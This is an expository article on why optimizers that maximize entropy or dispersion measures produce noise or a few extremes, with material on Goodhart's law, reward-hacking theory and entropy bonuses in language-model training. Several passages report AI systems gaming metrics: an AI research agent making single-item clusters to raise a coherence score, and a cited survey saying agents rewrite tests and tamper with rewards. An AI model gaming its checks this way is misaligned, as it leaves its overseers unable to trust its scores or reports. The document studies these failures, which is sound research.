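# Degenerate variety: what optimizers produce when they maximize entropy or dispersion

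## What a variety measure is and how it can come apart from valued variety

Suppose someone asks a program for a varied set of pictures and scores the set by how much the pictures differ, pixel by pixel. A program that searches hard for a high score will fill the set with static, even though every frame of static looks the same to the person who asked. Static scores well because two frames of random black and white dots differ completely at about half of their pixels, far more than two photographs usually do.

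A variety measure is a function that gives a number to how varied a collection or distribution is. Engineers use such measures to judge recommender systems, image generators and searches for new molecules. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) reviews the common ones. Valued variety means the differences between items that the people concerned care about. An outcome can get the highest possible score on a variety measure and have little or no valued variety. Such an outcome is called a degenerate maximum. Uniform random noise is a degenerate maximum when the measure is entropy over raw pixels, and static is very close to one when the measure is pixel distance.

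### Description, similarity, combination

A variety measure has three parts, and an error in any of them affects the final number. The first part describes each item, for example as a grid of pixel values, a tally of colours, or an embedding (a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to the item). The second is the similarity function, which scores how alike two items are. The third combines all the similarities into one number, for instance by averaging them.

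A description of an image can leave out too much or keep too much. A tally of colours is the same for a photograph and for that photograph with its pixels shuffled, so no later step can recover the difference. A pixel grid keeps everything, including the fine detail of static. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) held an image generator and its prompt fixed and adjusted only the random starting noise until a batch of four images scored as varied. The objective also included a quality score. Targeting colour tallies produced one sort of set, and targeting the features of different trained networks produced others. Each measure rose most when it was the target, but the other measures rose too.

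A similarity function can weigh differences between outputs differently from the people who see them. Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *T-DIG*, showed people images for the prompt "people sitting at a table with laptops and books" and asked what should vary. One person wanted different laptops and camera angles, another wanted the people to be doing different things, and a third wanted people of different ethnicities. T-DIG, the system they built, takes such a request in words and rewrites the prompt to match. CADS, an older method, adds noise to the generator's encoding of the prompt and doesn't let users specify what should vary.

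On one image model, CADS scored higher than T-DIG for variety under a general perceptual similarity function, by 0.540 to 0.452 on a scale from 0 (identical pictures) to 1 (wholly dissimilar). Under a similarity function restricted to the aspect the user had named, T-DIG scored higher, by 0.379 to 0.293. T-DIG's training targets that second score, which gave it an advantage, but human raters also found its sets more varied in the requested respect in 64 to 96% of comparisons with other methods. Every similarity function, including pixel distance, depends on a choice about which differences count.

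The combining rule can fail even when the distances are right. If three of four pictures are identical and the fourth is at distance 1 from each of them, the average over the six pairs is 0.5, the same as if every pair were 0.5 apart. Harrington and colleagues found in a user study that people preferred image sets optimized for measures that score the set as a whole over sets optimized for average pairwise distance. They think the main advantage of whole-set measures is that making a single image very different cannot raise the score.

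### Four formulas on four grey squares

Four simple formulas recur throughout the subject. A collection of four grey squares can illustrate them. Two squares have shade 0 (black), one has shade 0.4 and one has shade 1 (white), and the distance between any two squares is the difference between their shades.

Entropy is Shannon's measure of how evenly probability spreads over outcomes:

H(p) = −Σ p log p

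The sum runs over the outcomes, and logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits. Black has a share of 1/2 here and the other two shades have 1/4 each, so H = ½·1 + ¼·2 + ¼·2 = 1.5 bits. The distances between shades don't affect H, because any two shades are treated only as the same or different outcomes.

The average pairwise distance is a measure of dispersion, meaning how far apart the items lie under the chosen distance. For n items it is

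2/(n(n−1)) · Σ d(i, j), summed over all pairs.

The six pairwise distances are 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 1 and 1, which sum to 3.4 and average 0.57. The smallest distance is 0 because the black square is duplicated, and there are 3 distinct items. The table compares this collection with an evenly spaced one and with four squares that are all almost black.

| Shades | Entropy | Average distance | Smallest distance | Distinct items |
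|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.4, 1 | 1.5 bits | 0.57 | 0 | 3 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1 | 2 bits | 0.56 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 2 bits | 0.02 | 0.01 | 4 |

Each column contains a ranking that most people would reject. The collection with a duplicate has a slightly higher average distance than the evenly spaced one. Entropy and the count of distinct items give the evenly spaced squares and the nearly black ones the same score. The smallest distance ranks the four nearly black squares above a collection that contains black, grey and white.

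A measure can rank collections badly without having a degenerate maximum. Mironov and Prokhorenkova distinguish measures that fail at comparing two collections from measures that fail when maximized. The smallest distance between any two items is poor for comparison, because one duplicate makes it zero whatever the other items are. Yet maximizing it over four shades gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which is the even spread we would want. A measure with a degenerate maximum, however, must also rank some pair of collections wrongly, because it scores the degenerate collection at least as high as any better one.

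They then state three conditions that a good measure should meet when the number of items is fixed. Increasing any distance should increase the score (monotonicity), replacing a duplicate with something new should increase it (uniqueness), and small changes in the distances should change it only a little (continuity). None of the fourteen existing measures they reviewed meets all three. Average distance fails on uniqueness, the smallest distance fails on monotonicity and uniqueness, and the count of distinct items fails on monotonicity and continuity. They constructed two new measures that meet all three, but computing either one is NP-hard, which in practice limits it to small collections. The conditions apply only to the rule for combining distances and take the distances themselves as given, so a measure could meet all three and still score static highest.

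### Goodhart's law and optimization pressure

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of what they want, and a variety measure is nearly always a proxy for valued variety. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes the measure. Charles Goodhart's original remark, in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, was about statistical regularities that collapse when people use them for control. How far a measure departs from the goal depends largely on the optimization pressure, which is how hard and how widely a process searches for higher scores.

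Khanuja and colleagues trained a language model to write sets of four image prompts. In one condition, they rewarded it only for measured variety in the respect that the user had requested. The variety score rose from 0.333 to 0.617, but the pictures mostly stopped showing what the original prompt described, and their match to it fell from 0.865 to 0.228 on a scale from 0 to 1.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a similar failure in which the target was cluster coherence instead of variety. An AI research agent raised the coherence score by making ever finer clusters, until those at the deep levels of the hierarchy held single items, which made them perfectly coherent but useless. The engineers capped the number of levels and added a usability score. Across 15 runs and more than 150 iterations, the agent never met all three of their usability criteria at once, and they concluded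 that the trade-off was structural.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that go by the one name:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest noise.
- Extremal: very high scores lie in a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: somebody acts on the proxy, or on something upstream of it, and breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher alters the grades.
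- Adversarial: another agent with goals of its own exploits the fact that somebody relies on the proxy.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional mechanism with a basketball team drafted on height alone. It calls this mechanism the easiest of the four to beat, because one can use Bayesian reasoning to discount a high score in advance. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both can be right, since every inexact proxy has a gap between score and goal, but one can often predict the gap's size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a measure equal to the goal plus a random discrepancy, and finds that the severity of the effect depends on how the discrepancy is distributed. If it is normally distributed, the effect is very weak. If it has a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal, then among the top-scoring candidates a higher score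 goes with a *lower* value of the goal.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length as an example of the causal mechanism. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper set the adversarial mechanism aside because its models were too weak for it. That reason no longer holds, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists rewriting the tests and tampering with the reward among the known tactics of AI agents.

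The extremal mechanism is probably the most harmful one for variety measures. Among photographs, pixel distance is somewhat related to how different the subjects are. But photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel grids, and a strong search will move on to grids that aren't photographs, where that relationship no longer holds.

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) quantified optimization pressure in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from reward which actions to take, and its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. One of their two methods maximizes the proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward, plus α times the entropy of the policy. A large α keeps the choices close to random, so they define the pressure as λ = e^(−α), which runs from 0 (nearly random) to 1 (pursuit of the proxy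 alone). They built small artificial worlds, drew pairs of rewards at random, treated one of each pair as the true reward, and blended the two to make proxies at various distances from it. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as λ rose.

Their explanation is geometric. If we describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, the possible policies fill a flat-sided solid, and every reward function is a direction in that space. When the proxy's direction is within 90 degrees of the true reward's, a first step from the interior raises both. The search then reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it, which may lower the true reward, and searching harder makes it reach more faces.

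### Can a proxy be safe at any pressure?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy is safe to optimize however the search proceeds, and their answer is mostly negative. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable, relative to a set of policies, if they rank two policies in the set in strictly opposite orders. Otherwise, they are unhackable. An unhackable pair is uninteresting if both rewards rank all policies identically, or if one reward is trivial, giving every policy the same value.

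The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. If the set of policies contains an open set (roughly, some policy together with every small adjustment of its action probabilities), then only the uninteresting pairs are unhackable. The set of all policies that may act at random meets this condition, and so does the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score. Excluding policies with low proxy scores therefore does not make any other pair unhackable.

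The reasoning is simplest for a program that can flip a weighted coin at the start and then follow one of two policies. Suppose a pair of nontrivial rewards is unhackable, and the coin chooses between a policy that is best under both rewards and a policy that is worst under both. As the weight on the best policy goes from 0 to 1, both expected rewards rise linearly from their minimum to their maximum. Any other policy therefore has the same expected proxy reward as the coin at some weight a, and the same expected true reward as the coin at some weight b. If a and b differed, a coin with a weight between them would have a higher expected reward than that policy under one reward and a lower one under the other, which would make the pair hackable. So a equals b for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way. For programs that cannot flip a coin at the start, the proof uses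 the fact that expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state.

If the set of policies is finite and at least two of them behave differently, however, every reward function has a non-trivial unhackable partner that is not equivalent to it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, while one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

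The theorem concerns rewards for single steps, whereas variety measures score whole collections, so applying it requires treating the output of a complete collection as one action. Suppose there are finitely many possible collections and the program can randomize among them. Then, unless the variety measure and valued variety rank all such randomized choices the same way, or one of the two is constant, they rank some two policies in opposite orders. The theorem does not cover the entropy of the program's own output distribution, because that entropy is not linear in the probabilities.

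"Hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", as Skalse and colleagues put it, and the two offending policies may be ones that no real search would reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice. It requires that the proxy and the true reward be correlated under a base policy, and it counts as reward hacking any optimization of the proxy that leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as the less strict of the two. The fall in prompt match from 0.865 to 0.228 would count as hacking under this definition if prompt match is a fair stand-in for what users want and was correlated with measured variety before training.

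### Cheap differences crowd out valued ones

When a variety measure can conflict with valued variety, what an optimizer does often depends on the resources each kind of variety requires. The existence of a conflict is not enough to predict it. Suppose the items in a collection can differ in a feature people value, such as the subject of a picture, and in one they don't, such as the grain of the background. Let u be the spread in the valued feature and v the spread in the other. Each unit of u takes 4 units of resources, each unit of v takes 1, and 20 are available, so 4u + v can be at most 20. The largest possible value of u is therefore 5.

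Suppose the measure is u + v, and each unit of budget adds a quarter of a point through u or a whole point through v. Given 20 units, the optimizer puts them all into v, which produces a collection with u = 0, v = 20 and a score of 20. The collection with u = 5 and v = 0 would have scored 5.

Diminishing returns soften this without curing it. Let the measure be √u + √v. At the best split, the last unit of budget must add equally much through either feature:

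(1/4) · 1/(2√u) = 1/(2√v)

This gives √v = 4√u, or v = 16u. Substituting into 4u + v = 20 gives u = 1 and v = 16, with a score of 5. The collection with u = 5 and v = 0 scores 2.24. A more sharply curved measure, log u + log v, divides the total of 20 evenly between 4u and v. This gives u = 2.5, which is still half the maximum the constraint allows.

The same model explains how a bad measure can look excellent before anyone optimizes for it. Suppose that people who make collections without looking at the score always divide their spending evenly, whatever their budget B. Then u = B/8 and v = B/2, so the score, u + v, is always five times u and tracks valued variety perfectly across their collections. With a budget of 20, they reach u = 2.5 and a score of 12.5, while the optimizer reaches a score of 20 with u = 0.

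In this example, u falls gradually as optimization pressure increases. If a process tries n random ways to divide the full budget and keeps the one with the highest u + v, the expected value of u is 5/(n + 1). That is 2.5 with one try, 0.5 with nine tries and 0.05 with ninety-nine.

Wang and colleagues propose a similar explanation for large AI models. They hypothesize that a reward score compresses many human criteria into one number, and that training then pushes a model toward whatever raises the number most easily, such as length or formatting, because improving the reasoning is harder. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied a proxy that omits valued features, whereas the measure above includes a worthless one. Skalse and colleagues report that study's finding that optimizing such a proxy can drive the true reward arbitrarily low under suitable assumptions, including decreasing marginal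 utility.

The crowding out depends on v using less of the budget per unit than u. If each unit of v also uses 4 units of the budget, maximizing the square-root measure gives u = 2.5 and v = 2.5, and the plain sum is the same for every division of the budget. The crowding out also depends on a plentiful supply of v. If v cannot go above 4, maximizing either measure gives v = 4 and leaves 16 units of the budget for the valued feature, so u = 4. Pictures have no such limit, because a generator can vary the grain of a background in countless ways.

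## Why maximum entropy over raw outcomes is noise

Maximizing entropy over raw outcomes is an extreme case of this crowding out. Almost every way of filling a page with characters is worthless to a reader, so a distribution that spreads probability evenly over all of them gives almost none to the pages worth reading.

### Counting texts of 100 characters

Suppose there are N possible outcomes and no restriction on their probabilities. The uniform distribution, which gives each outcome a probability of 1/N, has the highest entropy. The proof needs only the fact that ln x is at most x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = 1/(Np) for every outcome whose probability p is above zero, and using natural logarithms for H, gives

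H − ln N = Σ p ln(1/(Np)) ≤ Σ (1/N − p) ≤ 0

The last step holds because the sum has at most N terms and the probabilities add up to 1. So H never exceeds ln N (log₂ N in bits), and it reaches that value only when every p equals 1/N.

If the outcomes are texts of 100 characters, each a letter or a space, there are 27^100 of them, and the uniform distribution over them has an entropy of 100 · log₂ 27, or about 475 bits. English carries far less, because a reader can often guess the next letter. Claude Shannon had people do this in experiments he published in 1951, and from their guesses estimated that English carries between about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character when the reader has already seen a long stretch of text. At one bit per character, 100 characters of English carry about 100 bits.

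A source with an entropy of h bits concentrates most of its probability on roughly 2^h outcomes. So about 2^100 of the 2^475 possible texts are plausible English, which is one in 2^375, or about one in 10^113. Shannon's range puts the power of 2 between 345 and 415, which makes no practical difference.

A typical draw from the uniform distribution has a space only about every 27 characters, and roughly one draw in 200 contains the string "the". The distribution includes every good sentence of that length, but it gives each the same probability as any particular string of gibberish.

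### Most long strings have no short description

The same kind of counting shows that noise is almost impossible to summarize. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and mathematicians call a string incompressible when that program isn't much shorter than the string itself. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−9) programs of n − 10 bits or less, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 512 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than itself, and fewer than one in 500,000 has one at least 20 bits shorter.

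English texts are among the rare strings that can be compressed. Given a program that predicts English well, about 100 bits are enough to specify a text that takes 475 bits to write out symbol by symbol. In any fixed code where no description is the beginning of another, the average length of the descriptions can't be less than the entropy of the source. Maximizing entropy therefore makes the average description at least as long as the raw string. Being compressible doesn't make a text worth reading, since a hundred repetitions of one letter also have a very short description.

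### Entropy depends on how we group outcomes

Computing entropy requires deciding which outcomes count as the same. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) considers a learning system that maximizes the entropy of what it encounters. In the limit, the system encounters every reachable object equally often. But the paper points out that if there are more objects than the system can ever encounter, the result depends completely on how it groups or smooths them.

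Suppose that, of six pictures, four show different dogs, one shows a cat and one shows a bird. If each picture is its own outcome, entropy is highest when each has a probability of 1/6, which gives dogs a total probability of 2/3. If the outcomes are species, entropy is highest when each species has a probability of 1/3, which could mean 1/12 for each dog picture.

| Distribution | Entropy over pictures | Entropy over species |
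|---|---|---|
| 1/6 for each picture | 2.58 bits | 1.25 bits |
| 1/3 for each species, dogs sharing equally | 2.25 bits | 1.58 bits |

The entropy over pictures equals the entropy over species plus the average entropy within a species. The entropy within dogs can reach 2 bits, but the entropy within cats is always zero because there is only one cat picture, so maximizing the entropy over pictures favors dogs.

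This also explains the gibberish, since the worthless texts can contribute up to 475 bits within their own group and the English ones only about 100. If we instead sort all texts into two outcomes, English and everything else, entropy is highest when half of the draws are English. But then all the knowledge of what English is comes from how we sorted the texts. The score also ignores variety within each group, so a program that alternates between one English sentence and one string of gibberish gets the full 1 bit.

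For continuous quantities, the choice of variable has a similar effect. The sum becomes an integral, h(f) = −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx, where f is the probability density. Suppose a machine cuts squares with sides between 0 and 1 metre. Maximizing entropy over the side length gives a uniform distribution of lengths, so half of the squares have sides under 50 cm. Maximizing it over the area, for the same range of squares, gives a uniform distribution of areas, so only a quarter have sides under 50 cm.

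In general, if y = g(x) for a smooth one-to-one function g, then

h(y) = h(x) + E[log |g′(x)|]

where E is the average over x. The extra term depends on the distribution, so it can change which distribution comes out on top. With uniform side lengths, the entropy is 0 bits over the side and −0.44 bits over the area (continuous entropy can be negative). One can remove the dependence by measuring entropy relative to a reference density, but someone then has to choose the reference density.

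### Jaynes's reply, and where the structure comes from

The main reply is that one should maximize entropy only under constraints. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among those that agree with what one knows. That distribution is as noncommittal as possible about everything else.

Jaynes's best-known example is a die whose average roll is 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. We want the probabilities p₁ to p₆ that maximize entropy, given that they sum to 1 and that the average is 4.5. With a multiplier μ for the first condition and λ for the second, setting the derivative for each face k to zero gives

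−ln p_k − 1 + μ + λk = 0, so p_k is proportional to e^(λk)

An average of 4.5 requires λ ≈ 0.37. Faces one to six then have probabilities of about 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347.

The tilt toward six comes entirely from the constraint on the average. Relabelling the faces doesn't change the entropy, so entropy alone gives no reason to make a six more likely than a one. Without the constraint, λ is 0 and every face gets 1/6. The constraint also lowers the entropy from 2.58 bits to 2.33.

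Text works the same way. If the only constraint is that letters appear as often as they do in English, the maximum-entropy source draws each letter independently at those frequencies. By Shannon's figures, this source has about 400 bits of entropy per 100 characters, and it produces gibberish. Matching the frequencies of letter pairs as well lowers the entropy to about 330 bits and produces partly pronounceable nonsense. Constraints strong enough to produce readable English would have to remove most of the remaining entropy.

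Maximizing entropy keeps probability from concentrating on a few of the outcomes that the constraints allow. Jaynes's method therefore works well when the constraints already exclude nearly everything worthless. Writing such constraints is the hard part and requires knowing what people value.

### How a bonus per token reaches the unsuitable tokens

Engineers face this problem when they train language models. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing from a vocabulary that often has around 150,000. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the model samples several answers, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct ones. Probability then concentrates on a few patterns, the sampled answers become similar, and learning stalls.

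*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent built on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Over 250 training steps, the agent's entropy per token fell from 0.188 to 0.070, and it stopped trying alternatives. The obvious remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds β times the entropy of the token distribution to the training objective.

At most positions in a text, a trained model gives nearly all of the probability to a handful of tokens. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, on average, fewer than five of the 152,064 tokens had a probability above one in a million. A distribution over five plausible tokens has at most 2.3 bits of entropy, while an even distribution over the whole vocabulary has 17.2 bits.

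The entropy bonus also gives the largest reward for raising the probability of the rarest tokens. Measured in nats, entropy changes at a rate of −(1 + ln p) as a token's probability p rises. That rate is about +12.8 for a token with p = 0.000001 and −0.9 for one with p = 0.9, so moving probability from the likely token to the rare one increases entropy. Because there are so many unsuitable tokens, a small gain for each can add up to a large total probability.

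Hu and colleagues add up these rates over the rare tokens to show where the pressure goes, but they note that the sum doesn't measure the size of the actual update. In a typical model, the pressure on a token's score is also proportional to the token's current probability, so the score of a single very rare token rises slowly at first. But because the tokens share a network, one update can raise the scores of thousands of them together.

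A toy calculation shows how much vocabulary size matters. Suppose that at each step one suitable token has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0. Maximizing expected reward plus β times entropy makes the probability of a token with reward r proportional to e^(r/β), the same form as for Jaynes's die. With β = 0.1 and ten possible actions, as in a simple video game, the suitable action has a probability of 99.96%. With the same β and 152,064 tokens, the suitable token has a probability of about 13%.

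Halving β to 0.05 reduces the total probability of the unsuitable tokens to only 0.03% at each step, but the chance of choosing at least one still grows with the length of the answer. The chance of choosing only suitable tokens is (1 − ε)^T, where ε is the probability of choosing an unsuitable token at each step and T is the number of tokens. This is about 85% for 500 tokens and about 8% for 8,000 tokens.

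Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *TRE* to explain why entropy bonuses do worse on long answers. The formula is pessimistic, since a model can sometimes recover from a stray token, but their experiments follow the trend it predicts. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct under different limits on answer length. On competition mathematics problems, bonuses with β of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy at a limit of 512 tokens, but every bonus they tried reduced it at limits of 4,096 and above. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, a bonus with β = 0.01 reduced accuracy by 30 percentage points at a limit of 32 tokens and by 64.1 points, to about zero, at 512 tokens.

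The reward lost to the entropy bonus also has an upper bound. Let V be the vocabulary size and M the number of equally good best answers, and suppose the bonus adds up over T tokens. A model that chooses evenly among the best answers gets the highest possible reward and has an entropy of ln M. No model can have an entropy above T ln V. So a model that maximizes the combined objective gives up at most β(T ln V − ln M) in reward, because the extra entropy could not make up for a larger loss. The term in parentheses is the same kind of gap as the 375 bits between random text and English.

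Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives a bound with this term for nearly optimal models. The bound grows with answer length and vocabulary size, and shrinks as the number of optimal answers increases. In an artificial task with 100,000 actions, Shen found that an entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but had no effect when 5 or fewer were.

### Runaway entropy

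In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus. With the bonus's coefficient β set to 0.005, the model's entropy exploded at step 40. On a competition problem, that model's probabilities for the first token were nearly uniform over the vocabulary, with many meaningless tokens near the top. Its answer was mostly meaningless, and entropy was high at almost every position. With β = 0.001, entropy did not explode, but the bonus barely slowed the usual loss of entropy.

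In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem using only the entropy term, with no reward. After 20 steps, its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems had risen from 36.0% to 63.4%, but it then fell quickly to zero as the output became random. The early gain is probably weak evidence that exploration helped. The researchers suspect that the model had only learned to format its answers properly, since a reward for format alone produced a similar improvement.

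An entropy bonus coefficient that is safe on one dataset can also fail on another. *Magistral* (2025) reports that, with the same β, the entropy of a 3-billion-parameter model fell during training on mathematics alone and exploded during training on mathematics and code. The developers dropped the bonus and instead raised the limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability. This kept entropy up on the mathematics data and let it decline on the mixed data.

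Verma had the same trouble within one task. Small bonuses failed to stop the collapse, and large ones led to incoherent noise. Verma argues that the pressure toward low entropy changes during training while the bonus stays constant, so a value that balances at one step is wrong a few hundred steps later. Shen's runs support this, as entropy under a constant bonus was steady at first but fluctuated wildly after about 200 steps. Verma's conclusion that a global bonus has no stable setting is too strong as a general rule. It rests on one practitioner's runs, for which the book gives no coefficients, and Jiang and colleagues trained with β = 0.001 for 714 steps without entropy exploding.

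### Where a small bonus helped

Small entropy bonuses sometimes help when a reward for correct answers also constrains the model. In the single-example study, training on the reward alone brought accuracy on the 500 problems to 71.8%, and adding a bonus with β = 0.001 raised it to 75.6%. Tripling β in a version with additional loss terms lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 73.6%.

Shen's results are mixed. In training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a plain bonus with β = 0.002 raised the score on a set of hard mathematics problems from 52.4% to 54.6%, but lowered it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American competition, from 19.2% to 16.7%. The run without a bonus took 57 GPU-hours to reach its best average score, and the run with the bonus matched that score in 49. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes strong results both with and without entropy bonuses and concludes that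 the value of a bonus depends heavily on context.

### Bonuses restricted to plausible tokens

Several groups have responded by changing which outcomes the entropy covers. Huang and colleagues compute it only over the two most probable tokens, or over the smallest set of tokens that together hold 99% of the probability. Shen leaves out the least probable tokens and adjusts β during training to keep the entropy within a chosen range.

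Jiang and colleagues compute entropy over only the most probable tokens, apply the bonus only at the positions where the model is most uncertain, and penalize departures from the starting entropy instead of maximizing entropy. Hu and colleagues tested a simple version, an ordinary entropy bonus that leaves out the rare tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Study | Model | Test | No bonus | Plain bonus | Restricted bonus |
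|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five mathematics tests | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Countdown | 64.1 | 63.2 | 67.0 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| Shen | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hard mathematics | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 57.9 | 53.2 | 58.1 |

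The restricted bonus did better in every row, though often by little. The comparison by Hu and colleagues tests the explanation most directly, because only the set of tokens changed, but it is small. Each problem on AIME 2024 is worth 3.3 points, and they didn't repeat the training runs to see how much the scores vary. Huang and colleagues' results on Countdown add some support. Widening the set from 2 tokens to 10 lowered accuracy from 66.3% to 65.0%, and raising the share of probability from 99% to 99.9% lowered it from 67.0% to 65.7%.

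Excluding rare tokens isn't always enough. When Jiang and colleagues kept both restrictions but went back to maximizing entropy, entropy still rose far too high, even with β = 0.0001, and the average score fell from 46.1% to 30.6%. This may be because they defined the plausible tokens by their share of the probability, so the set grows as the distribution flattens. Much of their method's benefit came from the penalty for moving entropy away from its starting value, which constrains entropy in a way that a bonus doesn't.

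Verma settled on a different method, Clip-Cov, which has no bonus. It blocks updates on the few tokens where training most strongly reinforces a choice the model already favours. Entropy then declined slowly, from about 0.73 to 0.64. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, however, Clip-Cov averaged 43.0%, lower than training with no entropy control.

Hu and colleagues' main proposal is to encourage variety among whole answers instead of single tokens. During training, they add a random number from 1 to 10 to half of the prompts. They reward low entropy when the model sees a number and, at half the weight, high entropy when it doesn't. This is a modified form of mutual information, which measures how many bits of information the number provides about the answer. The method reached 62.1% on AIME 2024 with the model in the table. When they gave the high-entropy term full weight, training became unstable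 and accuracy fell to 52.5%. On the weaker Qwen2.5-7B, the method produced the most varied answers of any method tested on AIME 2025, but its accuracy was 8.8%, against 10.8% for ordinary training.

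## Why maximizing distance gives a few extremes or a set of outliers

Entropy scores two near-duplicates as high as two opposites. Measures of dispersion do use the distances between items, but the collection that scores best depends on how the measure combines those distances.

### Average distance empties the middle

In 1982 the statistician C. R. Rao proposed measuring the variety of a population by the average distance between two members drawn at random. If type i has a share p_i of the population and d_ij is the distance between types i and j, the measure is

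Q = Σ p_i p_j d_ij, summed over all i and j

Rao's quadratic entropy (Q), a measure used in ecology, is the expected distance between two items drawn at random with replacement. For n equally weighted items, Q is (n − 1)/n times the average pairwise distance between distinct items, because both draws can land on the same item. With n fixed, maximizing one maximizes the other.

Suppose four types lie at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. If each has a quarter of the population, Q = 20/16 = 1.25. Putting half of the population at position 0 and half at position 3 eliminates the two middle types but raises Q to 2 · ½ · ½ · 3 = 1.5.

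No other distribution does as well. The distance between two draws is the number of unit gaps that separate them. A gap with a share F of the population to its left separates two random draws with probability 2F(1 − F), so

Q = Σ 2F(1 − F), summed over the three gaps

Each term is at most ½, and it reaches ½ only when F is ½. All three gaps can have half the population to their left only if nobody is between the two ends. The same argument works for a hundred types on a line, and also for the grey squares discussed earlier. Two black squares and two white ones have an average distance of 0.67, while four evenly spaced shades have 0.56.

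This maximum is shallow. Moving 5% of the population to each middle position lowers Q only from 1.5 to 1.49, so even a small incentive to keep the middle types would preserve them. Squaring the distances makes the maximum steeper, so the same move lowers Q from 4.5 to 4.1. If we instead take square roots of the distances, the distribution that maximizes Q keeps all four types, with about 34% at each end and 16% at each middle position.

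In more than one dimension, maximizing total distance favors extremes because an item's total distance to the others is a convex function of its position. At the midpoint between two positions, the total is at most the average of the totals at those positions. So if an item can move freely within a region, some point on the region's edge always gives a total at least as large as any point inside.

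For squared distances, there is an exact answer. Let c be the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the types, R its radius, z_i the position of type i and m the population's mean position. Then

Q = 2 (Σ p_i |z_i − c|² − |m − c|²) ≤ 2R²

Q reaches 2R² only if the whole population lies on the surface of the ball and its mean is at the centre. In k dimensions, k + 1 types are always enough for this, so two are enough on a line and three in a plane. In an embedding with hundreds of dimensions the number could be in the hundreds, so "a few extremes" is a better description of the result when the types are described by only a few dimensions.

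Ecologists have known for decades that maximizing Q can reduce the number of species, which János Izsák and László Szeidl showed in 2002. Sandrine Pavoine and Michael Bonsall later pointed out that several distributions can maximize Q.

At a maximum, every type that keeps a share has the same average distance to a random member of the population, and no dropped type has a larger one. *Information Geometry for Maximum Diversity Distributions* (Eguchi, 2024) turns the equal-distance condition into a system of linear equations and solves it for two sets of four species. In one set, the shares are 3/14, 3/14, 4/14 and 4/14, with a Q of 23/14, or about 1.64 (the paper prints this fraction upside down). In the other, the solution is proportional to −2, 4, 3 and −3, but shares cannot be negative. The maximum for that set puts half on the first species and half on the fourth, the two with negative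 values in the solution, for a Q of 1.5. So one can't find the maximum by deleting the types that come out negative.

### When dropping a type is right

In *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, Leinster and Meckes (2015) argue that losing a species can increase variety. They imagine a forest with one species of oak and ten of pine, all equally common. Adding an eleventh pine species, equally common, makes the forest even more dominated by pine. If any two pine species have a similarity of 0.9 and the oak has a similarity of 0 to all of them, the average similarity between two random trees rises from 0.760 to 0.771. Removing the eleventh pine species would bring the average back down to 0.760.

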